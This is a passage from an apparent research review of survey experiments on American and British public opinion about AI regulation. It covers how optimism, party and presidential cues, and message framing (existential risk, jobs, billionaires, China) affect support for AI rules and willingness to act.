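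Even if the fall is real, it is small. Average support for regulation was about 42 in the control group and about 37 among people who read the good news, which is still well on the side of support. The good news increased support for subsidies by more than three times the size of that fall. Part of the difference arises because the text discussed energy savings in buildings, which is what the subsidies were for. But it also suggests that people don't see promoting AI and regulating it as opposites, so good news can increase their support for subsidies without persuading them that AI companies need no supervision.

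### Three speeches and three petitions

The largest experiment also tested whether optimism affects people's willingness to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants first answered questions about their work, their politics and their knowledge of AI and robots, then described in their own words how these technologies were changing jobs. A language model classed 37% of the descriptions as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. Most of the rest were versions of "don't know".

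The researchers then randomly gave participants one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician, or no speech. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted profits for "tech tycoons", fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue.

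Next, they said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and chose any policies they liked from a list of nine. They could also pick one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three speeches, or decline to sign anything. The links to the petitions came at the end of the survey.

| Speech | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Willing to sign the petition to protect workers |
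|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% | 17% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points | −2.3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points | −1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (could be chance) | +0.9 points (could be chance) |

The optimistic speech slightly reduced demand for intervention. The reduction came entirely from people who had been pessimistic beforehand, and only the American reduction, 5.7 points, is clearly more than chance. In Italy there was no reduction. A politician may also be a poor messenger for good news. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 56% of Americans distrusted government and technology industry leaders who say AI will bring economic gains for everyone, while 36% trusted them.

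"Intervention" is an ambiguous word here too, because the optimistic politician promised to intervene in AI's favour. The list of policies is more specific. Surprisingly, among people who passed an attention check, support for constraints on big technology companies rose about as much after the optimistic speech (2.4 points) as after the pessimistic one (2.5 points). These constraints combined stronger regulation with breaking up monopolies. Support for education and redistribution also rose after every speech. Perhaps any speech about AI made people think harder about what governments could do, or just tick more boxes. Either way, there is no sign that the optimistic speech turned people against regulating technology companies.

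These changes probably didn't last. When the researchers re-surveyed 2,991 participants about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. With around 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points, but they should have noticed if the original 9-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups had persisted.

### Does talking about AI put people off acting?

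Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, and they suggest this as a reason parties had avoided the subject. Their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced speeches, which made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect, and its effect could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. A politician who warns that AI threatens jobs therefore doesn't seem to discourage people from signing.

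The two speeches reduced support for different petitions. The balanced speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the petition for promoting AI, by 3.4 points, which would matter little to a campaigner for worker protection. The optimistic speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the petition to protect workers, by 5.2 points in the United States. The United States was also the only country where the fall in willingness to sign any petition was statistically significant. The falls in Germany and Italy were smaller, but the difference between countries could also be due to chance.

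Older people reacted differently. Among the 2,664 participants over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign any petition by 6.7 points and the one to protect workers by 7.7. The researchers examined about a dozen subgroups, so the 6.7-point rise could be due to chance, but the 7.7-point rise is too large for that to be likely. Few people over 65 have jobs to lose, so these participants may have been thinking of younger people, as some older people in AARP's research did when they talked about AI. This is one of the study's more useful results for campaigners who want older voters to act on AI.

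All of these figures describe what people said they would do. Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or 320 people, did so on Change.org. The polling company had insisted on placing the links at the end of the survey, when some people may have lost interest. Others may not have wanted to put their names to a public petition after an anonymous survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the one to protect workers and 12% the one to promote AI.

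The researchers couldn't match signatures on the website to the speeches people had read, so the experiment doesn't show that any speech changed how many people actually signed. They calculate that the same signing rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. However, participants received the link after a 15-minute survey on the subject, and no campaign could repeat that with every American.

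The speeches were also milder than real politics. The imaginary politician belonged to no party and had no opponent, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when one party adopts AI as its cause and the other attacks it. In 2026, American candidates were campaigning hard on data centres. The speeches and petitions dealt with jobs, and none mentioned safety tests or losing control of AI. Someone reassured about jobs might still sign a petition about AI safety.

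Optimism seems to matter little to whether people want any rules for AI and more to how strict they want those rules to be. It does more to increase support for promoting AI, at least when people hear about a specific benefit. Its effect on political demand may be larger than polls suggest. The optimistic speech lowered the share who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% to about 61%, a loss of one supporter in 25. It lowered the share willing to sign the petition to protect workers from 17% to about 15%, a loss of roughly one in seven. Both estimates are imprecise, and people who say they are willing to sign may not do so. But if the pattern holds, hopeful messages about AI could leave the majority for regulation almost unchanged while reducing the number of people prepared to press for it.

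## Whom people credit or blame for AI

Whom voters press for AI rules depends on attribution, their judgement of who caused something or who is responsible for dealing with it. If most people saw AI as the work of one politician, their demand for safety rules might rise and fall with their opinion of that politician, regardless of developments in AI.

### Cause, responsibility and association

Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job after her firm buys an AI system that does most of her work. Her employer, which cut her post, caused this, perhaps along with the company that built the system. She might think it should be dealt with by Congress or her state's legislature, which could pay for retraining. She may also associate AI with the president because she keeps seeing him with the heads of AI companies, and she could do so without believing that he did anything. News coverage can strengthen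 such associations. Axios illustrated *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), a story about a poll on the two parties, with a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman sitting beside Donald Trump.

Misattribution is giving credit or blame to someone other than those who made the decision or have the power. A voter who credits a president with a powerful new chatbot is misattributing it, because a company designed, trained and released it. The president may deserve a little credit for policies that helped, such as quicker permits for power stations.

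People who blame a president for AI layoffs assume that AI caused the layoffs and that the president had some control over that, and they can be wrong about either. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, though Axios notes that research suggests fewer such losses. Toscano and Stone (2026) found in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that 2% of registered voters said AI had already taken their own job, but they warn that some of these voters may be wrong about why they lost it.

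The two figures are less far apart than they look. If 2% of people had lost a job to AI, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random group of 16 would be

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%.

Someone thinking of themselves and 15 acquaintances could therefore truthfully give the answer that 27% gave. This comparison is rough, because acquaintances are not a random group and the two surveys covered different ages, but the 27% figure doesn't prove that young people are wrongly blaming AI.

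Someone who says "I blame the president for AI layoffs" may also mean that he has done too little for the people who lost their jobs. That judgement about responsibility can be fair even if he caused none of the layoffs.

Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state AI laws, so voters who blame or credit him for trying to limit them have their facts right. But a president can't repeal a state's law by order, so anyone who thinks the order left states with no AI laws is mistaken.

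We found no study that directly measures misattribution about AI by asking respondents to name who made a particular decision and checking their answers against the record. Polls mostly ask whom people trust or approve of, which is different, because a voter can disapprove of a president's record on AI while knowing exactly which decisions were his.

### Who decided what

No single person or body controlled American AI policy in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump's December order told two advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. By May 2026, the president was reportedly considering a government review of models before their release, which Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, describe as a reversal of his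 administration's hands-off approach. On 2 June, he signed an order that asked developers for voluntary cooperation, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

Congress mostly decided against acting on AI. The original version of Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that states that regulated AI anyway would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and Republican leaders later failed to get a similar measure into another bill. States could therefore still write their own rules, and New York adopted the RAISE Act. Companies decided which models to build and release, and employers decided whom to lay off.

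Few American voters want the president to oversee AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's lead is odd, given how little people trust the heads of AI companies. Voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress, while younger voters preferred the industry.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 33% of respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, while 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. The share who were not sure was 42% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 31% among people aged 65 and over.

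### Why voters look to the president

Retrospective voting means judging those in office by how things have gone. Voters can hold politicians to account this way without following policy closely, but it works well only if politicians control the things voters judge them on. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters often punish presidents for events no president could control. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. They estimated that the attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about 3 percentage points in the state's beach counties that November. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later reanalysed the case and found little convincing evidence that the attacks affected the vote.

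A bias that Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in a 2009 study of natural disasters in the United States may matter more for AI safety. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage, by the study's estimate. A law that makes companies test AI before release is also preparation. If it works, voters see nothing happen, so the president who signed it may get little credit, while a president who responds forcefully after an AI disaster might get more.

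Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 81% of Democrats considered their vote for Congress a vote against Trump, and 44% of Republicans considered theirs a vote for him. Someone who already votes on that basis could easily credit or blame Trump for AI as well.

### Putting a name on a policy

Voters who know little about a policy can judge it by which party or politician supports it, a signal called a party cue. Ma and Miles (2025) tested such cues in two survey experiments that randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement. People supported the agreement less when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it.

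A president's name can strongly affect both his supporters and his opponents. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a randomised experiment by Politico and the polling firm Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, while his opponents would give up roughly $33 a month in savings to resist him.

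In another experiment, however, *Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*, Republicans cared more about a candidate's positions than about Trump's endorsement. The endorsement made a significant difference to both parties' supporters when the candidate held positions unusual for the party. Political cues may be able to influence opinion on AI, since neither party has a long-standing position on it.

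Toscano and Stone ran the closest experiment on AI policy, as part of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from regulating AI. Each respondent read about one candidate for Congress, either a Democrat or a Republican, with one of three positions:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
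- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially among their own party's voters. The party label mattered more for preemption. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. In the other states, Republican candidates did not lose support for backing it.

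Many Republican-leaning voters in Trump's strongest states therefore disliked a policy that Trump was promoting. This is evidence against the idea that people simply adopt their leader's view of AI. But the question didn't mention Trump, and some of these voters may not have known where he stood. The experiment also relied on people's own reports of how a position would affect their vote, which Toscano and Stone advise treating with caution.

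*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) instead examined how people react when a named party misuses AI. Some Americans read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, and others read about Republican candidates doing so. The party responsible did not become significantly less popular with its supporters or its opponents, but reading about the deception increased support for stricter regulation of AI, and even for a ban on developing it. At least in this case, people seem to have blamed the technology more than the party that misused it.

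A chatbot's political associations can also affect how people respond to it. DiGiuseppe and Robison, of Leiden University, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive when participants had read that it was biased against their party. The researchers didn't ask participants about regulation.

None of these experiments randomly attached a president's name to an AI safety policy. The nearest comparison is between two separate polls. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters about a plan "President Trump is considering" to test advanced AI for national security risks before release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% supported it. In a later AI Policy Institute poll reported by Star-Telegram, 64% of Republicans supported a formal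 review of the most advanced models. That question apparently named no politician.

Trump's name may account for some of that 13-point gap. But the first poll also mentioned national security, just after asking respondents how worried they were about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. A pollster could test the name's effect cheaply by asking half of one sample the question with the name and the other half the same question without it.

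### Neither party owns the issue

Polls don't clearly show which party Americans trust with AI. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 39% said neither party could do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question around the beginning of March. The table compares these two polls with two others.

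| Poll | Democrats better | Republicans better | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, earlier poll | 23% | 25% | A majority trusted neither or didn't know |
| NBC News, March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 33% neither, 24% both about the same, 4% not sure |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | About 3% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | 39% neither |

Fox evidently pushed people to choose a party, so its poll makes the public look divided into two camps, while the other polls show that most people are in neither. Polls taken within a week of each other in September 2026 put different parties ahead. Rothschild describes a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* claims a "significant advantage" for the Democrats. Voters were much clearer about wanting regulation than about which party should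 provide it. Rasmussen found that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI and 26% wanted it to stay out of the way.

Some people who trust neither party on AI are not cynical about politics in general. NBC also asked about seven other subjects, and the share who said neither party would do a good job was highest on health care, at 17%. At least 16% of voters must therefore have rejected both parties on AI but not on health care. They may not know what either party proposes on AI. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped run the survey, told NBC News that the issue was "up for grabs".

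Trump's ratings on AI also partly reflect a lack of opinion. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how he was handling it. *Trump and AI*, a mid-September online poll of 1,007 likely voters whose published results name no sponsor, found that 19% approved and 29% were not sure. Among Republicans in that poll, 77% approved of his performance as president, but 40% approved of his AI policy, 42% were unsure about it and 18% disapproved. Democrats were more consistent, with 95% disapproving of his performance and 86% of his AI policy.

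In the same poll, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% must have seen a difference between his priority and their own. People can evidently support a president and still want something else from him on AI.

### Does opinion of the president drive demand?

If people's demand for AI rules depended mainly on their view of the president, Democrats and Republicans should each want more regulation when the other party holds the presidency.

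People's confidence in AI follows this pattern. In the Rutgers surveys, Democrats were more confident than Republicans in late 2024, but Republicans were more confident by summer 2026. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024. Trump had won the election but had not yet taken office, so his policies can't have caused the change. The study suggests that people's support for powerful technologies may depend on how much power their party has.

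Trust in AI companies has also diverged by party. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. By February 2026, Pew Research Center found that the shares were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The gap for Anthropic, which has publicly clashed with the Trump administration, is 1 point.

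Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, while a Republican was president.

The parties' views on regulation are closer than their views of the president, but how close depends on the question.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour strict regulation (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
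| Support a formal review of advanced models (Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Say government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% | 68 points |

The partisan gap widens as survey questions come closer to a judgment of the current administration. People say the government has done "too little" when they want more regulation than they think exists. A Democrat and a Republican could want the same rules and still answer differently, because the Republican gives Trump's government more credit. Support for "more regulation" also depends partly on how much people think there is already, while support for "strict regulation" is a more direct measure of what they want.

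Another possible explanation for the 22 points is that Democrats are more worried about AI. Annenberg's spring figures make it possible to estimate how much this matters. The gap was then 24 points. The sum below takes each of the five views of AI's effect on the country, from very positive to very negative. It multiplies the difference between the parties' shares holding that view by the proportion of people with that view who said "too little":

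(−6 × 0.43) + (−6 × 0.47) + (0 × 0.57) + (2 × 0.79) + (9 × 0.83) ≈ 4 points.

Democrats' gloomier outlook would thus explain only about 4 of the 24 points. Some of the rest may come from Democrats' stronger support for regulation in general, but the 5-point gap on strict regulation suggests that this part is small. Much of the rest most likely reflects approval of the people in power, which the question also measures.

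Answers to another Annenberg question support this reading. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump of regulating AI, and 73% of Democrats said better while 68% of Republicans said worse. Across the whole sample, 24% said about the same, more than for any of the seven other subjects, including inflation (13%). If people were judging by presidential power, that answer should have been less common for AI than for inflation, since a president has more direct influence over AI rules than over prices. Perhaps many of the people who gave it had no idea what Harris would have done about AI.

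The evidence has two weaknesses. The surveys used different samples, and the Rutgers one was opt-in, so some of the differences in the table may not come from wording. The party gap can also be wide when a question doesn't mention the government. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. This gap would make sense if "too quickly" partly means that the wrong people are in charge, but Democrats may just dislike the speed more.

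A change of president would be a much better test. Under Biden, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government's regulation of AI, so if a Democrat wins the White House, Republicans may again become more likely to say that the government has done too little. Support for strict regulation should change much less. If it changed just as much, that would mean many voters who now seem to want AI rules were expressing their opinion of the president.

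## How framing changes support

A safety rule can win more or less support depending on how a campaigner describes it. Suppose a group wants a law that makes companies test powerful AI systems before releasing them. It could frame the law in at least four ways:

- stress one harm over another, by saying that the tests would protect jobs, children or human control of AI
- change the stated trade-off, by comparing the tests with no rules at all or with a complete ban
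- change the speaker, so that the argument comes from a scientist, a senator or a nurse
- tell a personal story, such as that of a patient whom an untested system misdiagnosed

Support can depend heavily on the stated trade-off. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban fell by two-thirds when safety standards were the alternative. Changing the speaker sometimes has very little effect. Brodeur and colleagues got similar results whether a scientist or a journalist delivered their texts about AI and energy.

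### Worry, support and action

A frame can change how worried people are, whether they support a rule, and whether they will do anything to get it adopted. An increase in one does not necessarily increase the others. A father who reads that chatbots can harm teenagers may become much more worried, but if he already supported regulation, a poll will not show any new support. His neighbour may start to support regulation and still never write to her senator.

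An American experiment from May 2024 shows that framing can affect worry more than support. Some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read one on its risks, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The table gives the differences from the control group on seven-point scales.

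| Measure | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article changed people's expectations of AI almost four times as much as it changed their support for regulation. The benefits article made people more hopeful without reducing their support for regulation, which fits the evidence that optimists still want rules. Participants had no chance to act on their views, so the experiment can't show whether politicians would have heard about the extra support.

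The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read. Each article also covered several subjects, so the results don't show which harm worried people most.

A single sentence seems to change support less. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 59% supported developing AI after a hopeful sentence and 55% after a frightening one. Adding pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference.

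### The dispute over existential risk

Campaigners disagree on whether to talk to the public about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some critics say talking about it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation or repeating society's biases. Others say it fails to get people to act.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first criticism in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment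 and 0.25 in the third.

Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they had run, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

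This is good evidence that one person can worry about both. It doesn't settle whether politicians can attend to both, since a minister who spends a year on extinction may have less time for biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi found that the headlines affected participants' concern. They also asked some participants about AI policies and about signing a petition for responsible AI, but their article doesn't report whether the headlines changed those answers.

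*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the second criticism most fully. It argues that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It also points out that search data showed almost no interest in "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The FrameWorks Institute, whose definition of AI as pattern-finding reassured people who feared a takeover, likewise advises advocates to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

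To find out which messages would work better, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. On average, each person therefore saw each message

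15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last.

The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only which messages people preferred. The resulting ranking of 18 messages could be the same whether all of them would have moved people to act or none would. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper is openly intended to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to want a clear winner.

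The results also fit the paper's title less well than its abstract suggests. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, so people did not always prefer messages about everyday harms to messages about catastrophes. They may have found weapons easier to picture than a loss of control. One unpopular message lowered the average for mental health, so a theme's rank can depend heavily on the wording of three sentences. Existential risk came fourth out of six among adults aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it did worst across all demographics.

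Jobs may be a weaker theme for campaigners than the ranking implies. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore lead people to retrain instead of writing to Congress.

An event at Harvard University suggests that a long conversation about extinction can change some minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk by Soares there in March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned Soares for 35 minutes, both raising objections and drawing out the argument, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180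 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

They twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so a few people near the middle of the group moving up can shift it from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

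People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15, nine raised theirs and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

This audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The event is therefore very weak evidence of how the same talk would affect people who would never have gone.

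These studies conflict less than they seem to. An American can find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction and still take extinction more seriously after reading about it. The ranking of messages is useful to a campaigner who has room for only one slogan. Hoes and Gilardi's result is more useful to a scientist deciding whether to mention extinction in an interview, because it suggests that doing so won't make listeners care less about present harms. Neither study shows whether warnings of extinction lead people to press for rules.

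### Five messages in Britain

The UK AI Compass, the British study by Stone, tested messages on a broader audience. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults, but the weighted results exclude those who declined to give their ethnicity or education, which leaves 2,774. The study reports both figures, and *UK Compass*, the online version from Stone's organisation, Diffusion, explains the difference. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* web page lists the Minderoo Foundation as its partner in the survey.

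The focus groups came later, in April 2026, with 48 people in five online sessions. The table describes Stone's six groups of respondents, or "mindsets". Its last column shows how many in each group preferred a statement about reining in billionaires to one about supporting innovation.

| Mindset | Share of adults | Typical outlook | Prefer reining in billionaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | Excited about AI and mostly content with its pace | 31% |
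| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | Use AI a lot, want rules and trust government more than most | 44% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | Highly educated, use AI a lot and worry about it | 77% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | Often unsure what to think | 55% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | Almost all worried, and very distrustful of government | 91% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | Mostly over 55, and rarely use AI | 68% |

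Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each of five recorded messages as it played, and rated each message again afterwards. On the second rating, a demand that AI companies get consent and pay for creative work scored highest, at 75. A proposal for an independent regulator that could switch off unsafe systems scored 73, and one to give workers and unions a say scored 72. A message about making Britain a leader in trusted AI scored lowest, at 67.

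The message closest to existential risk called for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards against "runaway risks". People found it the least persuasive message while they were listening, but rated it above the message about growth once they had time to think. Alarmed Populists gave it 77 on reflection, only two points less than they gave the independent regulator.

Diffusion concludes that a message works best when it names who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. This is plausible, but the five messages also differed in subject and proposed policy, so the conclusion rests on a handful of cases. Diffusion also interprets similar results differently. It treats the slider's fall below 50 in two mindsets during the message about workers as disapproval of the companies described, but treats the overall average's fall to 49.7 just after the message about runaway AI as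 disagreement with the message.

These scores also measure how persuasive people found a message, not how much it persuaded them. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws, so many people who gave the regulator message a high score probably already agreed with it.

The focus groups suggest why warnings about losing control of AI don't persuade some people. Three participants in one group dismissed the warning, and one of them, Freya, said you could "pull the plug out and it's gone." She was objecting to the message's account of how AI works. Someone who pictures AI as a household appliance has no reason to fear losing control of it, however vivid the warning. A message explaining why a system running in several data centres might be hard to switch off could persuade more of these people, but Diffusion did not test one.

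The groups also discussed who should deliver these messages, and nobody could name a person they trusted on AI. Of the institutions in the survey, independent regulators had the highest net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable), at +26 points. The government's AI Security Institute scored −8, mostly because few people knew enough about it to have an opinion. The survey didn't vary who delivered the messages, so it didn't test whether people find the institutions they like more persuasive.

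### Reining in billionaires

Diffusion claims that reining in billionaires was the only frame it tested that could unite supporters of the left-wing Green Party and right-wing Reform UK. Respondents chose between two statements. The first called for reining in billionaires and wealthy corporations who use technologies like AI to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages or, in another version, to take control of too much of people's lives. The second called for supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists behind such technologies. Overall, 64% chose the first and 27% the second. Among Green supporters, 90% chose the first, compared with 62% of Labour supporters and 55% of Reform supporters. Conservatives were almost evenly split.

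The survey found another unusual majority among both Green and Reform supporters. When a question about British AI mentioned dependence on the United States, 57% of each group called the subject very or extremely important.

The statement about billionaires didn't mention any law, so someone could agree with it because they want higher taxes on the rich, yet have no view on testing AI systems. The survey had no version of the statement that left billionaires out, so it can't show that mentioning them increased support. More people agreed with the survey's plainer question about strong laws to make AI safe.

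A campaign built on hostility to billionaires could drive away some Hopeful Regulators, who want rules and are also enthusiastic about AI. In that group, 52% preferred the statement about supporting innovation to the one about billionaires' fortunes. The people such a campaign could win over mostly supported regulation already.

Stone also writes that the version about taking control did slightly better among the most populist groups. But in the published figures, Alarmed Populists chose that version less often (85%) than the one about fortunes (91%).

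### The race with China

Opponents of AI rules often argue that safety tests would slow Western companies down and let China win. Researchers have considered how to answer this argument for years. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019) concluded from a survey of Americans that communicating the dangers of an arms race with China requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

Diffusion tested the effect of framing in its British survey. It asked a random third of respondents how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI capabilities. It added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" to the question for another third, and "before China does" for the rest. The table shows the share who answered "very" or "extremely" important, by the party they intended to vote for.

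| Voting intention | No rival named | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 63% | 55% |
| Green | 37% | 57% | 34% |
| Labour | 65% | 71% | 69% |
| Conservative | 56% | 69% | 63% |
| Reform UK | 53% | 57% | 69% |

With about 900 people answering each version, a difference of less than 5 points among all adults could easily be due to chance. Mentioning the United States clearly raised the importance people gave to British AI, but mentioning China made no clear difference overall. Among Reform supporters, however, mentioning China raised the share who thought the subject important by 16 points.

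Diffusion warns that the China wording "backfires" with Green voters, but the evidence is weak. The 3-point fall in the table could be chance. Among people who voted Green in 2024, the fall was 8 points, but only about 55 of them can have answered each version, so the margin of error is around 18 points.

People can want Britain to build its own AI without wanting it to drop safety rules. One of Stone's charts seems to measure support for such rules, because its title refers to "strong laws to regulate AI", but the title is almost certainly a mistake. In all six mindsets, the shares who answered "extremely important" match those for developing British AI, allowing for a point of rounding. The title would also make Market Optimists, the mindset most sympathetic to industry, the strongest supporters of regulation.

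This experiment therefore can't show whether people still support safety rules after hearing the argument about China. The AP-NORC poll described earlier can't show this either, because its American respondents rated human control of AI and competition with China separately.

In a better experiment, three groups would be asked whether companies should have to test powerful systems before release. The first group would see only the question. The second would first read that such tests could let China overtake the United States, and the third would read the same argument followed by a reply, such as that an American company's unsafe system could harm Americans whichever country was ahead. If support fell in the second group but not in the third, campaigners would know that they needed a reply ready. Without the third group, the experiment would show only how people respond to an unanswered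 argument.

### Stories about one's own life

Personal stories are a common answer to the complaint that AI risk is too remote. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually personal kind. Participants told an AI system about their circumstances, and it began a story about a future event in their lives. The participants continued it for several minutes, accepting or ignoring the system's suggestions as they typed.

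Neither experiment was about AI rules. In the first experiment's story (1,007 people), the participant waits 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second's (894 people), a cyberattack on satellites disrupts the participant's daily life. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

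| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
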